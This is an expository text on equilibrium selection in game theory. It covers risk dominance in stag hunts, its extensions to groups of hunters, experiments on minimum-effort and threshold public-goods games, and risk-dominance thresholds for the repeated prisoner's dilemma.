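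Kendall explained the gap between the two games differently, by how much a player's payoff depends on the other's choice. In the larger set of experiments, Silva finds no significant effect of that measure but does find a significant effect of the difference between the two equilibrium payoffs. The two measures always rise and fall together when the deviation losses are fixed, as they were in Kendall's games, so only comparisons across games with different losses can distinguish them.

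Silva's formula is a promising summary, but it has not yet been tested rigorously. Silva used the same ten experiments to estimate its effect and to measure its success. It correctly classified 78% of last-round choices in games where it clearly favoured one strategy, but fewer than a quarter of the participants played such games. When the ratio was within 5% of 1, it was not a significant predictor.

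### Losses of money and attitudes to risk

Subtracting the same amount from every payoff changes neither the deviation losses nor the advantage of the good equilibrium, but it can turn gains into losses. If we subtract 3.5 from each payoff in the usual stag hunt, Hare pays −0.5 or −1.5, so a hare hunter is certain to lose money. Stag pays 0.5 if both players choose it and −3.5 otherwise. Someone who refuses to accept a certain loss will choose Stag, and may expect others to do the same.

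Rydval and Ortmann tested whether such losses help people to coordinate in *Loss Avoidance as Selection Principle*. They found a shift towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but not a strong one. Devetag and Ortmann draw a similar conclusion from this study and one by Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda, and add that the effect appears mainly when a strategy is certain to lose money. This is another effect of payoff levels that no theory based on deviation losses predicts.

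Risk aversion is a more obvious possible explanation, because it raises the threshold for Stag when the payoffs are sums of money. Dal Bó and colleagues tried to remove its effect by paying a second group of 70 students in lottery tickets. In this procedure, which Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf introduced in 1979, each point adds one percentage point to the chance of winning a fixed prize, here $35. Players either win the prize or don't, so those who want the best chance of winning should maximise their average number of points, however much they dislike risk.

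The students who played for lottery tickets behaved almost exactly like those who played for money, with significant differences in three of the 16 games in the first round and in none by the last. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that attitudes to risk do not explain why the two criteria fail. However, Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos reported in 2021 that paying people in lottery tickets does not make them neutral towards risk in two standard tests. If it had no effect on the students at Brown either, we could learn little about the effect of risk aversion from the similarity between the groups. Jagau's finding that people mostly act on their beliefs is better evidence that doubt about others matters more than risk aversion.

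### Different cutoffs for different people

Together, the experiments suggest that the share of people who choose Stag falls gradually as its threshold belief rises, instead of dropping from everyone to nobody at 50%. This relationship also depends on the size of the joint gain, the group's early experience, and the other games its members are playing.

A group can respond gradually even if each person in it follows a fairly sharp rule. Silva notes that most students in Dal Bó and colleagues' data behaved as if they had a personal cutoff, choosing Stag whenever its basin of attraction was large enough. Cutoffs also differed from person to person in Van Huyck's test of global games. If one hunter accepts a threshold of up to 40% and another up to 70%, raising the threshold makes the first abandon Stag before the second. The group would behave as risk dominance predicts only if everyone had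 a cutoff of 50%.

Early rounds also matter because hunters have different cutoffs. A hunter who meets several cautious partners will expect less Stag in future and may become more cautious too, while meeting bold partners may have the opposite effect. In games with a very high or very low threshold, nearly everyone makes the same choice from the start, so chance meetings matter little. In the usual stag hunt, the threshold is 67% and Silva's ratio of 1.11 falls in the range where neither strategy reliably wins. Groups that play it could well end up at different equilibria, and their choices in the first few rounds would probably predict the outcome better than either criterion.

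## Groups of more than two players

Rousseau's deer hunt involved more than two hunters, and team production, bank runs and markets can involve thousands of people. In a two-by-two game, the equilibrium with the larger product of deviation losses also has the lower thresholds, occupies the larger area in the square of beliefs, and is the one selected by the global-games theorem. With three or more players, these properties can belong to different equilibria. Theorists who extend risk dominance to groups therefore have to decide which property matters, and their choices lead to different predictions.

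### How Harsanyi and Selten compare any two equilibria

Harsanyi and Selten wanted a criterion for any number of players and strategies, so they replaced the product of losses with a procedure. As van Damme sets it out, the comparison of two equilibria A and B runs like this:

1. Each player supposes that the others already know whether A or B is the solution. The player gives some probability *z* to all of them playing their parts in A, and 1 − *z* to all of them playing their parts in B, and then picks a best reply.
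2. Nobody else knows a player's *z*. Everyone treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and different players' values as independent. This produces a probability for each strategy of each player, which game theorists call the bicentric prior.
3. The tracing procedure turns the prior into an equilibrium. Each player's payoff is a weighted average, with weight 1 − *t* on the payoff against the prior and weight *t* on the payoff against what the others are actually choosing. At *t* = 0, players simply reply to the prior. The procedure follows the resulting equilibrium as *t* rises to 1, where the game is the original one.
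4. If the path ends at A, then A risk-dominates B, and if it ends at B, then B risk-dominates A. If it ends anywhere else, neither dominates.

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the prior probability of Stag is 1/3, so both hunters start with Hare and the path ends with both hunting hare.

From some other starting beliefs, the path forks. Suppose hunter 1 begins certain that hunter 2 will play Stag, while hunter 2 thinks hunter 1 is equally likely to play either strategy. Hunter 1 starts with Stag and hunter 2 with Hare, and both want to switch at *t* = 1/3. The path then splits into three branches, one to each of the game's equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten fix this by adding a small penalty that rises steeply as a player comes close to ruling out a strategy, which leaves a single path. They then let the penalty shrink to zero, and in this example the path ends at the mixed equilibrium.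 Van Damme reports that Schanuel and others found difficulties in the original argument for this version, but proved in 1991 that it always leads to an equilibrium.

### Cycles among three equilibria

The cycles that pairwise comparisons can produce appear even in a small symmetric game for two players. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 3 | 0 |
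| **B** | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **C** | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The players are in a strict equilibrium whenever they choose the same letter. Each gets 4 in all three equilibria, so payoff dominance does not rank them. A player who alone switches from A to B loses 4, while one who alone switches from B to A loses only 1, so A risk-dominates B. Similarly, B risk-dominates C and C risk-dominates A, with losses of 4 and 2 in each case.

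Harsanyi and Selten break such a circle by assuming that players expect each of the three equilibria with probability 1/3. Given that belief, A yields 7/3 on average and the other two yield 2 each, so the theory selects A, even though C risk-dominates it.

Van Damme (1990) pointed out in *On dominance solvable games and equilibrium selection theories* that this remedy ignores how lopsided each comparison is. The economists Werner Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen proposed in 1989 to use that information by choosing the equilibrium whose worst defeat is the narrowest. Van Damme gives an example with a cycle among three equilibria in which Harsanyi and Selten's remedy selects one and Güth and Kalkofen's selects another. Repeatedly deleting strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse leaves only the third, which many game theorists would regard as the obvious solution.

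Cycles are a problem for a theory meant to select a unique equilibrium, but they require at least three equilibria. A simple group stag hunt has only two strict equilibria, and even there, different extensions of risk dominance can select different equilibria.

### Four answers for three hunters

Van Damme and Carlsson compare the extensions in a game for *n* hunters. A hunter who hunts hares always gets *x*, a number between 0 and 1. A hunter who hunts stag gets 1 if everyone else does too, and 0 otherwise. Everyone hunting stag is a strict equilibrium, and so is everyone hunting hares. With two hunters, every extension selects Hare when *x* is above 1/2 and Stag when it is below, but with three hunters, each extension has a different cutoff.

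A hunter loses 1 − *x* if he alone switches from stag to hare, and *x* if he alone switches from hare to stag. With three hunters, the products are (1 − *x*)³ and *x*³, so multiplying losses still gives a cutoff of 0.5, as it would with a hundred hunters. Güth defended this rule in 1990 with a story in which a hunter treats the rest of the party as a single opponent because he expects them all to make the same choice. He also conceded that the rule may miss something strategic about larger groups, and it surely does, since one doubter among a hundred hunters is enough to make the stag hunt fail.

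Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance starts from the bicentric prior. A hunter who believes with probability *z* that both others will hunt stag will join them if *z* is above *x*, which happens with probability 1 − *x*. Since the hunters' values of *z* are independent, both others hunt stag with probability (1 − *x*)². Stag is the best reply if this probability is above *x*. The two are equal when *x*² − 3*x* + 1 = 0, so the cutoff is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. All three hunters have the same best reply to the prior, so the tracing procedure doesn't change their choices.

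In the global game, each hunter sees *x* with a small private error and hunts stag if the estimate is below a cutoff. If the hunters began with no idea of *x*, a hunter whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff is equally likely to have the lowest, middle or highest of the three estimates. With probability 1/3 it is the highest, and both of the others hunt stag. The hunter is indifferent when *x* is also 1/3, so that is the cutoff. For *n* hunters it is 1/*n*.

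Güth and Kalkofen's resistance dominance compares equilibria by how much doubt about each of the other players they can withstand. If *x* is 0.35, a hare hunter should stay with Hare unless each of the others will hunt stag with a probability above √0.35, or 59%, while a stag hunter should stay with Stag unless each of the others will hunt hares with a probability above 41%. Hare can withstand more doubt, so it is resistance-dominant. The two thresholds are equal at 50%, where the chance that both of the others hunt stag is 1/4, so Hare is resistance-dominant when *x* is above 0.25. The same calculation gives the basins of attraction in a large population whose members meet in threes, so in this game the resistance-dominant equilibrium also has the larger basin.

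| Rule | Chance that both others hunt stag, if *x* = 0.35 | Cutoff, 2 hunters | 3 hunters | 4 hunters | 10 hunters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of losses | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk dominance | 42% | 0.5 | 0.382 | 0.318 | 0.176 |
| Global game | 33% | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Resistance dominance | 25% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.002 |

At *x* = 0.35, the product of losses and risk dominance select Stag, while the global game and resistance dominance select Hare. Van Damme and Carlsson trace the disagreement to what each approach assumes about the correlation between the other players' beliefs and choices. If each of the other two hunters chooses Stag with probability 1/2, the probability that both do is 1/2 if they always make the same choice, but only 1/4 if they choose independently.

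Risk dominance combines both assumptions, and Güth objected to the combination in 1985. In step 1, each hunter expects the others to act as a bloc, hunting either stag or hares. In step 2, everyone treats them as independent of each other. Güth proposed assuming independence throughout, with a separate, uniformly distributed probability for each opponent. A hunter then joins the stag hunt only if the product of two such probabilities is above *x*. At *x* = 0.35, that happens 28% of the time, compared with 65% under the bicentric prior. The cutoff for three hunters falls from 0.382 to about 0.21.

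Güth is right that the two steps fit together badly, but complete independence is not obviously better. Hunters who suspect that their party has a custom, but do not know what it is, have good reason to expect the others to act alike.

### Adding up the gains

The global-games cutoff can also be derived without private errors, by using a potential. A potential assigns a number to each combination of choices so that when one player switches, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The stag hunt has a potential, though not every game does.

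If the potential is set at 0 when all three hunters hunt hares, the first two to switch to Stag each lose *x*, because the hunt still fails, and the third gains 1 − *x*. The potential when all three hunt stag is therefore 1 − 3*x*, which is positive if *x* is below 1/3. Choosing the equilibrium with the higher potential gives the same cutoff as the global game. At *x* = 0.35, the potential when all three hunt stag is −0.05, so this criterion narrowly favors Hare.

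The two conditions agree because the hunter at the boundary of the global game thinks it equally likely that none, one or both of the others will hunt stag. The expected gain from hunting stag is therefore the average of −*x*, −*x* and 1 − *x*, which is the potential divided by three. According to van Damme, the two conditions are identical whenever the safe choice pays a fixed amount and the payoff from hunting stag rises with the number of stag hunters. The rule also agrees with risk dominance in the two-player stag hunt, where the first hunter to leave Hare loses 2 and the second gains 1, for a total of −1.

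How much the rules disagree depends on how close the hunt comes to needing everyone. In a very large party, if the payoff from hunting stag equals the share of the party that joins in, all four cutoffs are 1/2. If the payoff is instead the square of that share, so that a hunter earns a quarter of the full prize when half the party joins in, the cutoffs are 0.5, 0.382, 0.333 and 0.25, the same as for three hunters who must all take part.

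In other games, the rules can even rank the equilibria in opposite orders. Bukowski and Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*, give an example with three players. A player who chooses strategy A gets 4 if all three choose it and nothing otherwise. A player who chooses strategy B gets 3 if all three choose it, 1 if two do, and nothing if no one else does. The bicentric prior puts a probability of 4/7 on A, which gives A an expected payoff of 1.31 and B 1.04, so A is risk-dominant. But in a population that plays in groups of three, A spreads only if more than 53.5% already play it, so B has the larger basin of attraction. The potential is the same for both equilibria, because it changes by −3, −1 and +4 as the three players switch from B to A one at a time, and these changes sum to zero. Learning and reasoning both favoured the risk-dominant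 equilibrium in two-player games, but in larger games a defender of risk dominance may have to choose between them.

As with two players, the global-games result depends on what the hunters are unsure about. If the only uncertainty is that each hunter has an independent 1% chance of meeting a hare too good to ignore, and *x* is normally 0.35, all hunting stag remains an equilibrium in parties of up to 105. In the global game, the hunters would abandon the stag in any party of three or more.

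### Minimum effort in large and small groups

The experiments mostly use a richer version of the same game, in which each member of a group chooses an effort level and receives the lowest effort in the group minus *c* for each unit of their own effort. If *c* is between 0 and 1, everyone choosing the same effort level is a strict equilibrium, whatever the level, because a player who adds a unit of effort loses *c* and gains nothing, while a player who drops a unit saves *c* but loses 1. Everyone does best when they all choose the highest level. Choosing between two neighbouring levels is a stag hunt that succeeds only if everyone takes part, with *c* in place of *x*, so the cutoffs in the table also apply to *c*.

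The best-known experiment is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Groups of 14 to 16 people chose whole-number effort levels from 1 to 7, with an effort cost of either 0 or 1/2. By the last round, 96% chose the highest effort when it was free. When it cost 1/2, more than three-quarters chose the lowest, which was the worst equilibrium for all of them. *An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) reports these figures and adds that choices varied a great deal when van Huyck and colleagues had people play in randomly matched pairs at a cost of 1/2.

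The results from large groups are strong evidence against payoff dominance. Refinements cannot explain them either, since every common effort level is a strict equilibrium when effort is costly. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty. But the design does little to distinguish between the extensions of risk dominance. With 15 people and an effort cost of 1/2, every extension selects the lowest effort except the product of losses, which is exactly at its cutoff. For pairs, a cost of 1/2 is the cutoff for every extension, so one would expect varied results.

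Goeree and Holt therefore moved the cost away from the cutoff. Sixty students at the University of Virginia played ten rounds in randomly matched pairs, choosing any effort from 110 to 170, with payoffs in cents. In three sessions each unit of effort cost 1/4, and in the other three it cost 3/4. The best reply at either cost is to match the other player's effort, so theories in which people simply move towards best replies imply the same behaviour at both costs.

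Efforts started near the middle of the range at both costs but differed clearly by the fifth round. In the last three rounds, average effort was 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost. By then, every choice in the low-cost sessions was above the midpoint of 140, and almost every choice in the high-cost sessions was below it. In two further sessions of twenty rounds, efforts did not move any closer to the extremes after the sixth or seventh round.

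The potential here is the lowest effort minus the cost of everybody's effort. When all choose the same effort *e*, it equals *e*(1 − *nc*), so it is highest at the top of the range if *nc* is below 1 and at the bottom if *nc* is above 1. Effort in Goeree and Holt's pairs moved in these directions but stopped well short of 170 and 110. To allow for mistakes, they add a term to the potential that is larger when choices are more spread out, and estimate its weight from the data. This version, which they call stochastic potential, gives average efforts of 154 and 126. It also has a basis in learning, because people who adjust their effort in whatever direction raises their own expected payoff, with some random error, end up with choices that maximise it.

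A harder test is whether the same weight predicts behavior in other groups. Goeree and Holt had two more sets of twelve students play in groups of three, one at a cost of 1/10 and the other at 1/2, so that *nc* was 0.3 and 1.5. Efforts began between 140 and 150 in both. At the higher cost, they fell to about the predicted 129. At the lower cost, they rose past the predicted 154, and everyone stayed at the maximum after the seventh round. These results are encouraging but not strong evidence, because there was only one session at each cost.

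The approach also works in a game where equal effort by all players is an equilibrium only at the lowest effort level. Goeree and Holt paid groups of three according to the middle effort instead of the lowest, so one member could slack without harming the others. At effort costs of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, stochastic potential predicts final averages of 150, 140 and 130. The observed averages were 157, about 137 and 113, which follow the predicted order but span a wider range.

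The product of losses does worst at explaining the effects of group size. Goeree and Holt cite a 1994 experiment by Knez and Camerer, again at a cost of 1/2, in which coordination worsened steadily as groups grew, with the largest drop between two players and three. Knez and Camerer suggested that a third player forces everyone to think about what the other two believe about each other. Potential explains the drop more simply, because *nc* rises from exactly 1 to 1.5. The product of losses cannot explain it, because it gives the same cutoff for every group size. Group size also matters in repeated dilemmas. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) likewise attribute a decline in cooperation in larger groups to strategic uncertainty.

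Raising the cost of effort changes the deviation losses, but it also reduces the gain from reaching the best equilibrium. In the two-player games, when both players raised their effort from 110 to 170, each gained 45 cents if the cost was low and only 15 cents if it was high. In two-player stag hunts, people respond to the size of the joint gain even when the deviation losses stay the same, so some of the effect that Goeree and Holt attribute to potential may come from the change in this gain.

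### Threshold public goods

Bolle and Spiller's *Not efficient but payoff dominant* (2016) provides the evidence most favourable to Harsanyi and Selten's full theory, in which payoff dominance comes first. In groups of four, each person decided whether to pay towards a project that would benefit all four. The project went ahead only if at least *k* people paid, and nobody got their money back if it failed. Some participants could pay 4 for a benefit of 10 and others 8 for a benefit of 20, so the cost was always 40% of the benefit. Eighty people played eight rounds at each value of *k* from 1 to 4, in groups that changed every round.

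When *k* is 4, this is the stag hunt for four hunters with *x* = 0.4. When *k* is lower, some members can benefit without paying. Because the players are in equivalent positions, Harsanyi and Selten's theory considers only equilibria in which they all behave alike, and selects the best of these for the group. When *k* is 2, a player's payment changes the outcome only if exactly one of the other three pays, so the player is willing to randomise if the chance of that is 40%. This happens when each player pays with probability 46%, and also at a lower probability, where everyone does worse.

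| Payers needed | Observed rate of paying | Harsanyi and Selten's full theory | Risk dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35–37% | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 49–56% | 46% | 0% |
| 3 | 61–63% | 78% | 0% |
| 4 | 74–81% | 100% | 0% |

The ranges in the table cover the participants with low and high stakes. Another eighty people played a mirror-image version with negative amounts, in which the group had to avoid triggering a loss. They behaved in nearly the same way, with the choices reversed. Across both versions, behaviour was significantly closer to the full theory than to risk dominance in 15 of 16 comparisons. In the stag hunt, 90% of participants paid in the second half of the sessions.

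Bolle and Spiller calculate risk dominance from a half-and-half mixture of the two equilibria being compared, instead of the bicentric prior. In the stag hunt, this means an even chance that each of the others pays, and both starting points select the equilibrium in which nobody pays. The bicentric prior puts a probability of 60% on each of the others paying, so all three pay with probability 0.6³, or 22%, below the 40% that would justify joining them. The global-games cutoff of 0.25 also rules out paying. Among the four rules, only the product of losses, with its cutoff of 0.5, selects the equilibrium that most people chose, in which everyone pays. Their optimism was justified, because at the observed rates the chance that the other three all paid was a little under half overall and above 70% in the second half of the sessions.

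Support for the full theory is only moderate, however. Bolle and Spiller fitted a model in which different people follow different rules, and estimated that 49% followed the Harsanyi–Selten equilibrium in the second half of the sessions, up from 30% in the first half. About 28% played as if they were in the mirror-image game, and about one in six paid every time. People also paid more often after a round in which their choice had been decisive, although they were about to join a new group and had no reason to react this way in any equilibrium.

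The matching may have helped the optimists. Each session had only eight people. The experimenters reshuffled them into two groups of four in each of 32 rounds, so any two participants met between about 11 and 16 times. They could not identify each other, but a person who kept paying could still hope to improve how the other seven behaved. Goeree and Holt's participants met each other far less often.

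### Which extension predicts best

A direct way to compare the cutoffs is to vary the safe payoff and see where people switch. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) did this in *Measuring strategic uncertainty in coordination games* by finding the sure amount that each participant considered as good as a risky option whose success depended on how many others chose it. They found that group behaviour was fairly predictable even though these games have several equilibria, and that neither the pure nor the mixed Nash equilibria described it. Given how the others behaved, the most profitable cutoff was close to the global-game cutoff.

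On present evidence, the global-games cutoff, or potential with an allowance for mistakes, is the best single extension of risk dominance. It correctly predicts the direction of the effects of both cost and group size, and Goeree and Holt's version came reasonably close to the averages in groups it had not been fitted to. The evidence that it is better than the bicentric prior is weaker, because for three players the two rules give different predictions only when the cost is between 0.333 and 0.382, and Goeree and Holt used costs of 0.1 and 0.5.

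Heinemann and colleagues' finding is also about which choice is best, not which one people usually make. They report that when success required most of the group, most participants overestimated its probability. Participants' choices fitted beliefs about whether the group would succeed, but not beliefs about what each member would do. This gives some support to Harsanyi and Selten's first step, which treats the opponents as a bloc, and counts against Güth's proposal to treat each opponent separately.

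The global-games cutoff fails most clearly in the stag hunt in Bolle and Spiller's experiment, but it also fits at least one other result badly. Bolle and Spiller cite a 2013 study by Feltovich and others with groups of two to seven people. Without communication, between 37% and 45% contributed, and group size made no difference.

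## Applying risk dominance to the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A prisoner's dilemma played only once has a single equilibrium, so there is nothing for risk dominance to select. Applying the criterion requires first turning the dilemma into a coordination game.

Economists usually describe the dilemma with four letters. *T*, the temptation, is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator. *R*, the reward, is what each player gets if both cooperate, and *P*, the punishment, is what each gets if both defect. *S*, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates against a defector. In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* is the highest of the four, followed by *R*, *P* and *S*. One version of the game that Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, used has these payoffs:

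| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 40, 40 | 12, 50 |
| **Defect** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

The product rule only makes sense when both outcomes are strict equilibria. Mutual cooperation is not one here, because a player who alone leaves it gains 10. A player who alone leaves mutual defection loses 13. If *T* were 60, each player would gain 20 by leaving mutual cooperation, and the product of 400 would exceed the 169 for mutual defection. The rule would then seem to favour cooperation because the gain from defecting was larger.

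### Players who dislike inequality

One way to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium is to change what the players want. In a model that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999, people care about their own money but also dislike having more than the other person, and dislike having less at least as much. Lahiri (2026), in *Generalized Risk Dominance with Strong Inequality Aversion Solves The Prisoners’ Dilemma*, applies this to a dilemma with money payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. In the main example, each unit by which a player is ahead takes 0.71 off that player's utility, and each unit by which a player is behind takes off 0.72. The game becomes:

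| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 8, 8 | −7.2, 2.9 |
| **Defect** | 2.9, −7.2 | 5, 5 |

A lone defector still gets 10 in money, but enjoys it so little that cooperating would have been better. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both strict equilibria. A player who deviates alone loses 5.1 from mutual cooperation and 12.2 from mutual defection, so defection is risk-dominant. Cooperating is the better choice only if a player is at least about 71% sure that the other will cooperate.

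Lahiri shows that ordinary risk dominance always selects defection in games of this kind. A dislike of inequality increases both the loss from leaving mutual cooperation and the loss from leaving mutual defection. The loss from leaving mutual defection is already larger, and it increases by at least as much as the other because people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

In *Stochastic Dominance and Generalized Risk-Dominance for 2×2 Coordination Games*, Lahiri (2026) reverses the result by changing the players' beliefs. Ordinary risk dominance treats every probability of the other player cooperating as equally likely. Lahiri's generalised version lets a player put more weight on one half of the range. In the example, this version selects cooperation if each player is at least 85% sure that the other is more likely to cooperate than to defect. In the usual stag hunt, anything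 over 75% is enough to select Stag.

Lahiri's justification is that the players may have conveyed a strong preference for the better outcome. That comes close to assuming the trust that a selection theory is supposed to explain. Lahiri's condition is also demanding, because with these payoffs a player must lose more than 0.55 units of utility for each unit they are ahead. Anyone who loses more than 0.5 would rather give a dollar to a poorer partner than keep it. Some people may have such preferences, but most applications of risk dominance to the dilemma rely on repetition instead.

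### Reducing the repeated game to two strategies

Suppose the same two people play the dilemma repeatedly. After each round, they play another with probability δ, called the continuation probability. The expected total number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is two if δ is 0.5 and four if δ is 0.75.

A strategy for this game is a plan for every possible history, so there are infinitely many. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners’ other Dilemma*, whose approach Dal Bó and Fréchette adopted, compare cooperative strategies with the strategy of always defecting. The usual cooperative strategy is grim trigger, which cooperates until anyone defects and then defects for ever. If the players choose between these two at the start, the row player's expected total payoffs are:

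| | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | *R*/(1 − δ) | *S* + δ*P*/(1 − δ) |
| **Always defect** | *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ) | *P*/(1 − δ) |

If both players use grim trigger, each gets *R* in every round. If only one does, the other gets *T* and the grim player gets *S* in the first round, and both get *P* from then on.

With the payoffs of 50, 40, 25 and 12 and a δ of 0.5, the table becomes:

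| | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 80, 80 | 37, 75 |
| **Always defect** | 75, 37 | 50, 50 |

This is a stag hunt. A player who alone leaves the cooperative equilibrium loses 5, while a player who alone leaves the always-defect equilibrium loses 13, so always defecting is risk-dominant. If δ is 0.75 instead, the four payoffs are 160, 125, 100 and 87. The corresponding losses are 35 and 13, so grim trigger is risk-dominant.

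### The two thresholds

A player who defects against grim trigger gains *T* − *R* in the first round, then gets *P* instead of *R* for the remaining rounds, of which there are δ/(1 − δ) on average. The deviation loss is therefore

δ(*R* − *P*)/(1 − δ) − (*T* − *R*).

Cooperation is an equilibrium if this is not negative. Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

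In the example, this is 10/25, or 0.40.

A player who tries grim trigger against someone who always defects loses *P* − *S*, and loses it only once. The game is symmetric, so grim trigger is risk-dominant if the first loss is larger than the second:

δ(*R* − *P*)/(1 − δ) > (*T* − *R*) + (*P* − *S*).

Rearranging this, and following the usual convention of including the borderline case, gives

δ ≥ (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*).

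In the example, the threshold is 23/38, or about 0.61. When δ is between 0.40 and 0.61, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium but not the risk-dominant one.

The sucker's payoff appears only in the second condition. If *S* falls from 12 to 0, the first threshold stays at 0.40, but the second rises to 0.70. If *S* rises to 25, the same as *P*, a player loses nothing by trying to cooperate, and the two thresholds coincide. For decades, economists who studied cartels and long-term contracts mostly used the first condition, which describes a player who is certain that the other will cooperate and so has no reason to consider *S*. According to Spagnolo and Blonski's discussion paper *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, an earlier version of their article, cooperation is therefore often implausible even where it is an equilibrium.

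*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), simplifies the conditions by measuring payoffs in units of *R* − *P*, the gain from mutual cooperation. If *g* is the gain from defecting against a cooperator and ℓ is the loss from cooperating against a defector, the first threshold is *g*/(1 + *g*) and the second is (*g* + ℓ)/(1 + *g* + ℓ). Strategic uncertainty therefore raises the threshold as much as adding ℓ to *g* would.

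Blonski and Spagnolo chose the payoffs in their example so that the reduced game would be Aumann's stag hunt, with payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0. The underlying prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 10/3, 3, 7/3 and −14/3, and δ is 2/3. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/3, but it is risk-dominant only when δ is at least 11/12.

Aumann's argument about promises applies to the other repeated dilemmas too. A player who plans to defect in every round still wants the partner to start by cooperating, because that yields *T* instead of *P* in the first round. A promise to play grim trigger is therefore never self-signalling. Since people may still believe such promises, Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, proposes a separate critical value of δ for players who can talk first. Its predictions differ from those of both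 standard thresholds.

### The size of defection's basin

In the reduced game, the threshold belief for grim trigger is 13/18 (about 72%) when the losses are 5 and 13, and 13/48 (about 27%) when they are 35 and 13. If a large population contains only these two strategies, the threshold is also the size of defection's basin of attraction. When δ is 0.75, the population moves towards always defecting only if fewer than 27% of its members start with grim trigger.

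Dal Bó and Fréchette used three values of *R* and kept the other payoffs the same:

| *R* | Cooperation is an equilibrium from δ = | Grim trigger is risk-dominant from δ = | Threshold belief if δ = 0.5 | Threshold belief if δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | none | 81% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 72% | 27% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 38% | 16% |

When *R* is 32 and δ is 0.5, no belief justifies cooperating, so the basin of always defecting covers everything.

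The size of the basin is more informative than a yes-or-no answer about risk dominance. It can also rank games differently from the margin by which δ exceeds the first threshold. That margin is 0.42 when *R* is 48 and δ is 0.5, and 0.35 when *R* is 40 and δ is 0.75. Defection has the smaller basin in the second game, 27% instead of 38%, even though the smaller margin would suggest that cooperation is harder there. The margin above the second threshold has a subtler defect, which Dal Bó and Fréchette point out in their survey. One could also measure the distance to the boundary in units of *g* or ℓ, and this might change the order of the games. Measuring robustness by beliefs avoids this arbitrary choice.

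As δ approaches 1, the basin of attraction of always defecting shrinks toward zero. The loss from being exploited stays at 13, because it happens only once, while the benefit of cooperating grows with the expected number of rounds. At a δ of 0.99, cooperating is worthwhile even if a player thinks there is only a 1% chance that the other will cooperate. Roger Myerson noticed a similar effect with tit-for-tat in 1991. This effect suggests that evolution should lead very patient players to cooperate.

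### Axioms for the repeated game

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the second threshold from axioms instead of from a table of strategies. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, summarises their conditions roughly as follows:

1. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes nothing.
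2. A higher δ never makes cooperation less likely.
3. Cooperation disappears if the sucker's payoff becomes bad enough.
4. Whether players cooperate depends on a sum of separate terms for *R* − *P*, *T* − *R* and *P* − *S*.
5. *T* − *R* and *P* − *S* have the same weight in that sum.

The two differences in the last condition are the immediate gains from defecting against a cooperator and against a defector. If they count equally, the rule compares their total with *R* − *P* multiplied by a weight that depends on δ. In games where *S* equals *P*, a player risks nothing by cooperating, so the rule should agree with the ordinary equilibrium condition. That makes the weight δ/(1 − δ). In the example, the gains total 23, and the weighted value of *R* − *P* is 15 when δ is 0.5 and 45 when δ is 0.75.

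The third axiom rules out Harsanyi and Selten's original theory, which would select mutual cooperation whenever it is an equilibrium, however low *S* is. Most people would probably accept the axiom for that reason. Equal weights are easier to dispute. Someone who thinks players mind being exploited twice as much as passing up a temptation would double the weight on *P* − *S*, which would raise the threshold in the example from 0.61 to 0.71. Breitmoser instead objects that the axioms are about the payoffs of a single round and give little idea of what strategies the players would use.

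Blonski and Spagnolo begin with strategies. They measure how risky a cooperative equilibrium is by comparing the players' deviation losses in it with those in the equilibrium where both always defect. They can't use Harsanyi and Selten's full procedure because it works only for finite games. In an infinite game, the equilibria can be so close together that the tracing procedure has more than one possible path or none.

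They therefore keep the first step, the bicentric prior, and drop the rest. At a δ of 0.75, a player who has no idea how confident the other is expects grim trigger with a probability of 35/48, or 73%. This is well above the 27% needed, so the player chooses it too. At a δ of 0.5, the player expects grim trigger with a probability of only 28% and would need 72% to choose it, so both players defect. The axioms give the same boundary.

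### Why grim trigger

In the full repeated game, neither of the two equilibria is strict. A player whose partner uses grim trigger does equally well with grim trigger, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation, because all three cooperate in every round when nobody defects. The smallest deviation loss is therefore zero, so the product rule cannot rank the equilibria unless the game is first reduced.

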